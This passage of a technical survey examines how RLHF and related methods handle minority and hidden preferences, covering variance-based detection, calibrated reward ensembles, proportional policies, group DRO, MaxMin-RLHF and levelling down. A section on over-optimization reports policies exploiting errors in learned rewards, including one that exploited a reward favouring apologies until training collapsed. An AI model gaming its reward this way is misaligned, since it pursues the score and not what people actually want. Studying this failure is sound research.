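The spread can warn a developer about hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize it for a whole dataset as

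$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

which is 1 when the response alone explains all the variation in scores and falls as more of it comes from something unrecorded. They tried this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 when they combined the two without saying which was which. The method had detected the missing information.

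They also scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, so that it had to satisfy even the harshest plausible judge. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The cautious scoring reduced this to 13.4% with the second version of the method, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

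In that dataset the hidden factor split the comparisons in half, but a rare preference affects the data much less. Suppose 1% of people give scores that differ from everyone else's by two standard deviations of the ordinary scores. This adds about 0.04 to the unexplained variance, which would lower an $r^2$ of 0.89 to about 0.86, a drop that a developer would have no reason to notice.

Cautious scoring could hurt a minority. The loss for one pair contains only the sum $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so it's impossible to tell from that pair alone which response people disagree about. If the disagreement is attributed to the reply that mentions the Pell Grant, cautious scoring will penalize that reply, even though low-income students need it. The formula also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so the method can't learn that the people who dislike one table also dislike the next.

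### Two populations with the same comparisons

A better algorithm would not remove all of these limits, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. The following example adapts one from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An assistant can answer a question with a table, a list or plain prose.

| Ranking, best first | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
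| Table, list, prose | 98% | 99% |
| List, table, prose | 1% | – |
| Prose, table, list | 1% | – |
| Prose, list, table | – | 1% |

In both populations, 99% of people prefer a table to a list, 99% prefer a table to prose, and 99% prefer a list to prose. In the first population, 1% of people like lists best, and a table is everybody's first or second choice. In the second, nobody likes lists best, and 1% of people like tables least, as screen reader users might. A developer who always gives a table does little harm in the first population, but in the second gives that 1% their last choice every time. The developer can't tell from anonymous comparisons which population it is serving, however many comparisons it collects.

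The strength of people's preferences is hidden too. The earlier result that comparisons can't reveal mean utility assumed that people reliably pick what they prefer. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for people who choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, where stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. For example, votes between A and B split evenly if everyone is indifferent. They also split evenly if 90% of people prefer A by 0.22 and the other 10% prefer B by 10, although the mean reward is then 0.8 higher for B. If the minority preferred B by 20, the votes would be practically the same, but the mean reward would be 1.8 higher for B.

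Shirali and colleagues also prove that a weighted average is the only way to combine people's rewards that never depends on information missing from the comparisons. This rules out the max-min rule, which picks the option whose lowest reward is highest. Suppose one type of user gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, while another gives A 2 and B 1. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Now add 5 to both of the first type's rewards. Every comparison stays the same, because comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, but the lowest reward is now 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. A max-min rule therefore needs an outside convention for where each group's rewards start.

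Finally, the votes don't show whether people disagree at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what a single question reveals when people must choose one of two answers. They distinguish three quantities:

- $\mu$, the average answer, with one response counted as $+1$ and the other as $-1$;
- $\tau$, the persistent disagreement, which is the variance between people in their own average answers;
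- $\alpha$, the share of answers in which the person had no preference and in effect tossed a coin.

Anonymous choices determine $\mu$ exactly but give only upper bounds on the other two quantities, $\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$. If the vote is 99 to 1, $\mu$ is 0.98. One possible explanation is that 1% of people always want the unusual answer, which makes $\tau$ about 0.04. Another is that everyone slips once in a hundred times, and a third is that everyone is undecided 2% of the time. In both of these cases $\tau$ is zero. A developer should serve the minority in the first case, ignore the noise in the second and ask the user in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous choices can reliably tell such cases apart.

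### Matching the population without finding its groups

Some researchers accept that the groups cannot be recovered and try to match the recorded disagreement directly. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a collection of weighted reward functions. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error $\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

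The training procedure adds one reward function at a time. The first learns to match the share of votes each response received, whereas developers usually keep only the majority's verdict. Each later function learns from the remaining error, and the program then adjusts all the weights. Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets with several judgments for each pair of responses. Two to four functions often matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward function that always picks a winner could. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

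A developer could train a separate assistant on each function, then let users choose one or show them several answers. This could help people with rare goals a lot, as long as one of the functions represents them.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a minority of 1% is represented. Leaving such a group out changes the predicted share by at most 0.01 on any pair, so it adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, but for an error of 0.0001 that is on the order of 10,000 functions. The data are also coarse, because with four annotators for each pair, a 1% minority is absent from 96% of the pairs and looks like a quarter of the population in nearly all the rest.

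Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that differ too much from what most people want while keeping the collection nearly calibrated. This guards against extreme views, but it measures only how often a function disagrees with the population. If 1% of people disagree with everyone else on half of all pairs, a function that represents them perfectly disagrees with a randomly chosen person 49.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the majority's function. The procedure could easily remove the minority's function, even if these people only want answers without tables.

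Kim and colleagues do guarantee something to every minority. Their goal, population-proportional alignment, is to give each answer about as often as people like it best. Comparisons don't reveal how many people like an answer best, but they do limit the number. If only 1% of people prefer prose to a table, at most 1% can like prose best. Let $u_i$ be the lowest share of votes that answer $y_i$ gets against any rival. The policy gives each answer the probability

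$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In both populations above, $u$ is 0.99 for the table and 0.01 for each of the others. The assistant therefore gives a table 98% of the time, and prose and a list about 1% of the time each. These rates match the first population almost exactly. In the second, the lists are wasted, but the assistant still gives prose about as often as people want it.

In general, an answer that a share $w$ of people like best gets a probability of at least $w / \sum_j u_j$. With $M$ possible answers, the sum is at most $M/2$, because the lowest shares $u_j$ of any two answers can't add up to more than 1. The favourite answer of a 1% minority therefore gets a probability of at least $0.02/M$, or 0.1% of the replies when there are 20 possible answers. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ times its share.

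But a proportional share of replies is not much use to a particular person. The policy has no information about who is asking, so the blind man gets prose in about one conversation in a hundred, and so does everyone else. In the second population, 97% of replies match the user's first choice, compared with 99% if the assistant always gives a table. The method works better where variety is valuable in itself, such as in recommendations or story ideas, than where each person needs a particular kind of answer.

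A proportional policy's recommendations are also much less popular overall when there are many options. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF always recommended one film, and people preferred it to a random film 77.8% of the time. The proportional policy scored 59.9%, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share, on average over 50 trials. With a small language model and groups of 80% and 20%, the gain for the worst-represented group was less clear. When the groups differed in how expert an answer they wanted, that group got 14% of its proportional share, against 13% with DPO. When they differed in whether they wanted a friendly tone, the figures were 50% and 38%.

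### What more answers from the same person would add

Two changes to data collection would remove much of this ambiguity. One is to ask the same person more than once. Saravanan and colleagues prove that persistent disagreement can be read off from two rates:

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

When a vote splits 99 to 1, two randomly chosen people disagree about 2% of the time. Asking the same people again helps show whether the 1% are a stable minority or people who made mistakes. Nobody in a stable minority or majority would change their answer, whereas mistakes would make people contradict themselves about 2% of the time, giving 150 repeated questions a 95% chance of catching at least one contradiction.

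Real data would be messier. If everyone also slips 10% of the time, a stable minority of 1% makes a difference of only 1.3 percentage points between the two rates. For one question, it would take about 7,500 pairs of answers of each kind for that difference to equal two standard errors. The result also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first once their preferences are fixed. People who remember their first answer will probably repeat it, which will make their slips look like stable preferences.

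Asking the same person different questions about the same preference is more efficient. Suppose again that 1% of people dislike tables, everyone else likes them, and everyone slips 10% of the time. Someone who rejects a table once has only an 8% chance of belonging to the minority, since most such rejections are slips by the majority. After two rejections the chance is 45%, after three it is 88%, and after five it is 99.8%.

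Linked answers also help with mean reward. Shirali and colleagues correct DPO using just one additional comparison from each person, which gives information about how much people differ. The correction is approximate, but it brings the trained policy closer to the one that maximizes mean reward. They also give a loss that finds this policy exactly with enough data, if every type of user judges every pair. That loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no exact loss of this kind can use the others. If ten types each had an even and independent chance of preferring either response, they would all agree on about one pair in 500. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

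The other change is to ask about three responses at a time, which doesn't require knowing who answered. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary choices are not enough to learn people's hidden differences and that annotators should rank three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for normally distributed rewards. Pairs can't reveal how people's rewards for different responses vary together, but picking the best of three can. People rank A first, B second and C third exactly when they prefer B to C but don't pick B as the best of the three, so

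$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three})$$

This is enough to separate the two populations in the table. In the first, 1% of people pick the list as the best of the three, and in the second nobody does. A developer would need to ask about 300 people from the first population to have a 95% chance of hearing from at least one who picks the list.

A "no preference" button would measure indecision directly. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a program had to decide whether each question called for ignoring noise, personalizing or asking the user. With only forced choices, it performed near chance. Adding either repeated answers or the button settled part of the decision, but the program was reliable only when it had both.

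None of this makes a rare group larger. Suppose about 1% of people dislike tables and a developer can collect 10,000 comparisons about them. Asking 10,000 people one question each would reach about 100 people who dislike tables, but the developer couldn't tell which they were. Asking 500 people 20 questions each would identify nearly everyone who dislikes tables, but there would be only about five of them.

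## What a learned reward does to worst-case training

Even when a developer knows which group made each preference comparison, worst-case training must still identify the worst-served group. Group DRO does this by comparing the groups' losses, and MaxMin-RLHF by comparing their learned rewards. Either method can pick the wrong group when the reward is learned from people's choices. Policy training adds two more problems, because it exploits errors in the reward and keeps the assistant close to a reference policy that may rarely give a minority what it wants.

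### Rewards in different units

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose. If one group picks A over B 90% of the time, the fitted gap is $\ln 9$, or 2.20. If another group picks A 60% of the time, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. People in the second group may care less about the difference, or they may care just as much but read the responses in a hurry. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the general rule that doubling the randomness in people's choices has the same effect as halving every reward gap. People who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would then label it correctly 75% of the time.

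The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't put the groups' rewards on a common scale before comparing them. Suppose one group prefers A 90% of the time, another prefers B 60% of the time, and a single policy serves both without information about which group a user belongs to. Comparisons determine only the gap between each group's rewards for A and B, which is 2.20 for the first group and 0.41 for the second, so the developer also has to decide which response counts as zero. The following results ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If each group's less preferred response counts as zero, the max-min policy gives A only 16% of the time, because the second group's reward can't exceed 0.41. If each group's preferred response counts as zero, the other response has a reward of -2.20 for the first group and -0.41 for the second, and the max-min policy gives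 A 84% of the time. If the gaps were equal, it would give A half the time with either choice of zero.

One remedy is to rescale each reward using its preference group's average and spread, as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* does. When a model had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, this raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. The rewards in that test came from correct answers, so the result doesn't show how well rescaling works for rewards learned from comparisons. Rescaling also gives a nearly indifferent group as much influence as one with strong preferences. It brings every group's average close to zero, so the rescaled rewards can't show which group is worst off.

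Another remedy is to maximize the product of the groups' rewards, a rule called Nash welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses it as one of three rules for combining rewards estimated from labelled groups. Doubling one group's rewards doubles the product for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In the example, with the less preferred response at zero, the product is largest when the policy gives A half the time, whatever the size of the reward gaps. However, the rule still needs a zero point, and it doesn't work if some rewards are negative.

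*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids comparing groups with each other. It measures each group's distortion, which is the average utility the group could get from its best fixed mix of responses, divided by the average utility the policy gives it. The algorithm looks for a mix that would beat the policy in a vote within the group, and trains the policy until no mix wins by much. It was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups and one simulated comparison per person in training. Worst-group distortion averaged 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mix would have given the worst-off group 8% more utility than the policy did. The average was 1.28 for a method that learns one mix for everyone.

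The algorithm requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and its guarantee weakens for small groups. The guaranteed error margin for a group with 1% of users is about ten times as wide as for the whole population. Converting votes to utility also assumes that everyone chooses with the same consistency, so differences between groups remain a problem.

### Noise that no model can remove

Suppose people in one group pick the response they like less 30% of the time, through haste or confusion, and people in another do so 5% of the time. A model that knew everyone's preferences still couldn't predict these slips. If a share $f$ of choices are slips, the lowest average loss on new comparisons is

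$$L^* = -f \ln f - (1-f)\ln(1-f)$$

which is 0.61 for the first group and 0.20 for the second.

Group DRO keeps shifting weight to the noisier group after the model has learned all it can about both. If the groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.1, 100 updates at these losses give the noisier group 98% of the weight. The other group's loss could then triple, from 0.20 to 0.61, before group DRO shifts weight back. At a loss of 0.61, the model would predict that people in that group pick their preferred response about 55% of the time, when they pick it 95% of the time. If the noisier group is the majority, group DRO takes protection away from the rare group.

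Annotators differ in how noisy they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgments varied across items on the same theme in a dataset about harm. Inconsistency varied continuously, with no clear divide between good and bad annotators. A group with only a few members could therefore be unusually noisy by chance.

The natural fix is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss and minimize the largest excess:

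$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big]$$

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example in which a model must guess one number for two groups and is scored by squared error. The answer is always 0.1 in the first group. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no guess can have an expected loss below 0.25. The model can guess 0.3, with losses of 0.04 and 0.29, or 0.6, with losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Group DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is lower. But 0.6 gives the first group a loss 0.21 higher than its better guess would, while 0.3 gives the second group a loss only 0.03 higher than its better guess would.

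Excess loss can mislead as well. In another of their examples, slightly simplified, three models have these losses:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the largest excess selects the second model, although the third is almost as good for group 1 and much better for group 2. This happens because group 1's excess is measured against the first model, which fails group 2 completely.

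Estimating $L_g^*$ is the harder problem. A developer could ask several members of a group about the same pair of responses. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the average of $m$ annotators' votes estimates the true rate of preference with a variance that falls as $1/m$. But a handful of votes makes people look more consistent than they are. With four votes per pair, the lowest loss calculated directly from the vote shares would average 0.46 and 0.11 for the two groups above, instead of 0.61 and 0.20. Each pair would also use four of a rare group's few comparisons. The alternative is to train a model on that group alone, but the group has too little data to make the model a reliable standard.

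### A documented failure in speech recognition

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) show how harmful it can be to compare groups by losses that aren't comparable. They trained speech recognition models on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. The usual loss for this task, CTC, tends to be higher for longer recordings, and its lowest achievable value also depends on the language and the acoustics. Many of the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish extra weight even though the models already handled it well.

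Group DRO had a higher error rate than ordinary training on the worst-performing language in 7 of 14 comparisons, and a higher average error rate in all 14. Four of the seven failures were in comparisons with exactly one hour of training data per language, so unequal amounts of data can't explain those four.

Bartelds and colleagues write that the ideal loss would include only the excess above each language's minimum, but that this minimum is difficult to estimate. They instead give each batch roughly the same total length of audio and soften the weight update:

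$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\big(\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}$$

A group that already has a large weight $q_g$ gains less from the same loss, and $\alpha$ controls how much less. This method, CTC-DRO, had a lower error rate on the worst language than ordinary training in all 14 comparisons, by as much as 47.1%. In a test with two models, restoring the original update raised the worst language's error rate from 57.5% to 102.1% for one and from 71.5% to 194.2% for the other. (Error rates can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.)

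The softer update limits the effect of unequal minimum losses but doesn't correct for them. Of the two groups with losses of 0.61 and 0.20, the noisier one would end up with 81% of the weight if $\alpha$ were 0.1. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, another value that Bartelds and colleagues tried, that group would still end up with all the weight.

### Noise in single comparisons

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, deal with noise one pair of responses at a time. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from the share $q$ of votes that a response received. It then assumes that the true share is less favourable to whichever response the model currently ranks higher, by

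$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $\rho = 0.03$, it treats a 60% majority as 51.5% and a 95% majority as 91.2%. The best-fitting reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.06 in the first case, but only from 2.94 to 2.34 in the second. DPO-PRO could therefore stop training from exaggerating a narrow majority, but it does little for a minority of 5%. When only one person has judged each pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the correction is zero, and the method is identical to DPO.

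The results were mixed. One test used a reward model to compare the trained models' replies with the preferred replies in a public dataset. With clean labels, the best version of DPO-PRO won 32.6% of the comparisons and DPO won 29.8%. When labels were wrong with an added probability of 30%, DPO was ahead, 28.2% to 27.8%. At 60%, DPO-PRO led 24.1% to 21.8%. The researchers added the same noise for everyone, so the test doesn't show what happens when one group's labels are noisier than another's.

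Caution about noise can also work against rare goals. In a second task, models wrote rules for deciding which people in a maternal health program should get phone calls. When asked to favour the young and the elderly, the DPO model also favoured people with low incomes, while the DPO-PRO model left income out. Kim, Verma and colleagues say that DPO had picked up uncommon interpretations from noisy data. Avoiding such interpretations is usually sensible, but it fails a person who means something uncommon.

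*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) describes a way to train image generators that deliberately reduces the influence of minority judgments. This makes training more accurate if those judgments are mistakes, but if they come from a minority with stable preferences, it removes what little evidence there was of what that minority wants.

### Errors that training exploits

Training a policy on a learned reward pushes it toward high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 by training policies against reward models of different sizes and scoring the results with a separate reference model. They tracked both the learned reward and the reference score as the policy moved away from its starting point (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025), and found that optimizing an imperfect reward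 too hard can eventually lower the reference score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a more recent case in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. Three responses have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response therefore has the highest score. The starting policy gives it only 2% of the time and gives the other two 49% of the time each. Applying the usual penalized objective to these numbers produces the following results as the penalty $\beta$ gets weaker:

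| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of the worst response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

Mild training helps because the reward is right about the two common responses. Stronger training finds the rare response that the reward overrates.

The learned reward has larger errors for a group with few comparisons, so training is more likely to select responses whose learned rewards are too high. Suppose training amounts to picking the response with the highest learned reward from 100 candidates, whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the learned reward have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the majority and 1 for a minority with a hundredth as many comparisons. If true rewards and errors are normally distributed, the response picked for the majority has average learned and true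 rewards of about 2.5. The response picked for the minority averages a learned reward of about 3.5 but a true reward of only about 1.8. Under a max-min rule that compares learned rewards, the minority would appear better served, so training would focus on the majority instead.

No one seems to have directly measured over-optimization separately for each group, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is indirect. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which studies image generation with several reward models at once, compares how well the models predict human preferences and hypothesizes that the weaker ones are easier to exploit. A pooled reward model that predicts a minority's choices worse than a coin toss, as Chakraborty and colleagues observed at a ratio of 10 to 1, would be weak for that minority. But they reported win rates only for finished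 policies, which can't show whether the minority's satisfaction rose and then fell during training. To find out, researchers would need members of each group to judge the policy at several points during training. If the minority's satisfaction peaked earlier, a stopping point chosen for the average user would be too late for the minority.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model can do well on them and still lead to long, repetitive responses that people dislike. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking calibration within each group. For example, when a model predicts that 80% of a group will prefer a response, about 80% of that group should prefer it.

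There are two main ways to reduce the errors. One is to train on everyone's comparisons and then fine-tune a copy on the minority's, as Zhao and colleagues do in their work on personalized reward models. The copy then only has to learn how the minority's preferences differ from the minority's few comparisons, although it may keep majority preferences on topics those comparisons don't cover. The other is to be pessimistic. Zhong and colleagues estimate a range of plausible rewards for each group and train on a cautious estimate from it. This discourages the policy from exploiting rewards that are too high by chance, but it can also discourage unusual responses that only a small group wants, because their ranges are among the widest.

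### Starting far from what a minority wants

The penalty that limits over-optimization also keeps the policy close to the reference policy. If the minority's preferred response earns $\Delta r$ more reward than the standard one, training multiplies its odds under the reference policy by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time and the standard one 99%, $\Delta r/\beta$ has to exceed $\ln 99$, about 4.6, for the minority's response to become more likely than the standard one.

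Because $\Delta r$ depends on how consistently people choose, the penalty affects some groups more than others. The table shows how often the trained policy would give the minority's response to a user it can identify as being in the minority.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Group members agree 90% of the time | Group members agree 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 2% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 37% |

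Even with a weak penalty, the group that agrees 60% of the time gets the response it prefers in just over a third of conversations. This happens although the reward model has learned the group's preference perfectly and the policy's input identifies who is asking.

Training may also fail to reach these figures. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the policy produces. If the policy writes four answers to a prompt and each has a 1% chance of being the kind the minority wants, there is a 96% chance that none of them will be.

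Lowering $\beta$ for the minority would bring the policy closer to what the learned reward favours, but also expose the minority to the largest errors in that reward. Changing the reference policy avoids this trade-off. If fine-tuning on examples of what the minority wants raised the share of its preferred response from 1% to 10%, the threshold would fall from 4.6 to 2.2. Fairly few examples could be enough, but people who know what the minority wants would have to write or check them.

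Some measures of fairness leave out the effect of the reference policy. Brodkey and colleagues separate a group's shortfall into a part caused by disagreement within the group and a part caused by the requirement to stay near the reference. But they calculate distortion against the best mix of responses that meets this requirement. Their experiments limited the KL divergence from the reference to 0.5. If the reference gives the minority's response 1% of the time, a policy within that limit can give it at most about 22% of the time. That policy would have a perfect distortion of 1, even if the group wanted the response every time. The coffee experiment couldn't reveal this problem for rare responses, because its reference policy gave all four coffees equal probability.

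### Making the reward or the policy robust

A developer can apply worst-case training when learning the reward, when training the policy, or at both stages. Ramesh and colleagues state that the first two options lead to the same loss. Their argument starts from a policy that maximizes the worst group's reward, minus the usual penalty. Write $x_g$ for a prompt that names the user's group. For any such prompt, the quantity to maximize can be rearranged as

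$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x_g,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \beta \ln Z(x_g) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$$

where $\pi^*(y \mid x_g)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_g)\,e^{r(x_g,y)/\beta}$, and $Z(x_g)$ is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

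Because each prompt names the group, a single unrestricted policy can equal $\pi^*$ for every group and so do as well as possible for all of them, including the worst off. Worst-case policy training therefore has the same solution as ordinary policy training, and DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the policy stays the same.

This proves slightly less than Ramesh and colleagues state. Substituting that formula into a reward loss gives the group-robust DPO loss only if the reward loss already takes the maximum over groups. An ordinary reward loss gives ordinary DPO. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, though, the two DPO losses share a best policy, because ordinary training then fits each group as well as possible and so also minimizes the loss of the worst group.

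When prompts name the group, worst-case training can help only if data, model capacity or training time is limited. If capacity is limited, group weights determine which group's preferences the model represents accurately. If training time is limited, they affect which preferences it learns first. Limited data is harder to overcome, because extra weight on a few comparisons doesn't make them more representative.

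When the policy isn't given the group, it can't equal $\pi^*$ for groups that want different things, and the result depends on whether the reward step or the policy step is robust. In the earlier example of two groups that disagree about A and B, a single reward trained to minimize the worst group's loss scores A and B equally, since favouring either would raise one group's loss. Training on that reward would leave unchanged a reference policy that gives each response 50% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF, which makes the policy step robust, gives A about 16% or 84% of the time when the penalty is small, depending on which response's reward is set to zero.

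## What the protection costs, and which goals should get it

When an assistant can't tell which group it is serving, helping one group can mean failing another. Suppose 90% of users want answer X, 10% want answer Y, and everyone gets a utility of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other. If the assistant gives every user X with probability $p$ and Y otherwise, the majority's expected utility is $p$, the minority's is $1-p$, and the average is $0.1 + 0.8p$.

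When the assistant doesn't know who is asking, always giving X produces the highest possible average, 0.9, but leaves the minority with 0. An even mix gives both groups 0.5, which is the most the assistant can guarantee to everyone. An assistant that knew who was asking would give everyone 1, so the trade-off comes entirely from missing information.

### A dial between the average and the worst case

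In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two objectives:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss of group $g$, the developer chooses the weights $\mu_g$, and $\chi$ is a setting between 0 (only the average counts) and 1 (only the worst group counts).

With the example's utilities and weights equal to the groups' shares, the quantity to maximize is $(1-\chi)(0.1+0.8p) + \chi \min(p, 1-p)$. When $p$ is above one half, the slope in $p$ is $0.8 - 1.8\chi$, so the best policy is always to choose X when $\chi$ is below 4/9 and to mix evenly when it is above. A developer who wants a 70/30 split can't get it by adjusting $\chi$, because that split is optimal only at exactly 4/9, where every mix from 50/50 to all X scores the same.

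The setting at which the jump happens also depends on the size of the minority. At a setting of 0.4, a minority of 16% never gets Y, but a minority of 17% gets it half the time. If the developer weights the two groups equally, the average is 0.5 under any policy, so any setting above zero produces the even mix.

A logarithmic loss like DPO's behaves more smoothly. If $p$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers X, the best value of $p$ is $0.9(1-\chi)$ until that reaches 0.5, which again happens at $\chi = 4/9$. But policy training can still turn a small change in $p$ into a large change in behaviour. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

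### Lower averages, more data and more computation

The even mix lowers average utility by 0.4. But protection doesn't always lower the average, because worst-case training raised it in the cooking experiments described earlier.

Small groups also need more data. The groupwise method of Brodkey and colleagues limits how far any fixed mix of responses could beat the policy in a vote within each group. Guaranteeing a margin of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 190,000 comparisons for the whole population, given four responses, six groups and the settings of their coffee study. For a group with 1% of users, it takes about 20 million, because the method samples people at random. At the size of the coffee study, the formula gives no guarantee for any group smaller than about 73% of the respondents, although the measured results were good.

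Choosing better comparisons reduces the data needed. If each comparison includes a response that the current policy is likely to give, the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of responses instead of the number of pairs. With 20 responses, the requirement falls by a factor of ten.

Protecting rare goals has increased computation by anywhere from under 5%, with group DRO, to about 100%, with regret-based resampling. Methods that train a separate model for each group need more computation as the number of groups grows.

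### Levelling down

A developer can also close the gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when the other group gains nothing from the loss. Giving everyone a useless third answer would be levelling down, since both groups would get 0. The even mix is not, because the minority gains what the majority loses.

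Their main example is a program that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When flagging more of them would cause too many false alarms, the developers can still shrink the gap by marking some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

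This happens because many fairness measures require equal performance without specifying a level. The most efficient way to equalize two groups is often to change the least certain decisions in both. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the programs reached parity partly by lowering the advantaged group's results. The toolkits' usual reports left out this loss because they showed only the gap between the groups.

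Worst-group training doesn't reward levelling down, but it doesn't always prevent it. If one group's utility falls from 1 to 0.5 while the other's stays at 0.5, the minimum is unchanged, so an objective that contains only the minimum doesn't penalize the loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend instead setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of cancers that the program must catch.

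### Helping the minority without hurting the majority

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one group better off and none worse off. In the example, no Pareto improvement on always giving X is possible, because every Y given for the minority takes an X from the majority. One becomes possible when the assistant gets information about who is asking, or when training has not made full use of the information the assistant already has.

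PAFO, Zhao and colleagues' method for training personalized reward models, uses both. Its reward model takes a user's identity and past choices as input. Training starts with a general model of everyone's choices and a copy fine-tuned for each minority group. The general model serves as the specialist for the majority, and each copy as the specialist for its minority group. PAFO then trains a final model to match both the recorded choices and the relevant group's specialist on each comparison. Only the final model goes into use, and it needs no group labels. The table shows the percentage of simulated users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

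| Reward model | Dataset 1: minority | Dataset 1: majority | Dataset 2: minority | Dataset 2: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalized | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalized, with reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improved on the personalized model for both groups in both datasets. Its advantage over reweighting is less certain. For the first dataset's minority, the difference was 5 of 300 test comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also tried only weights from 1.1 to 1.3, although balancing a 15% minority against an 85% majority would take a weight of about 5.7. Nor is PAFO guaranteed to help every group. The theory shows that training moves in a direction that helps all groups if an error term stays small.

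### A floor for a protected group
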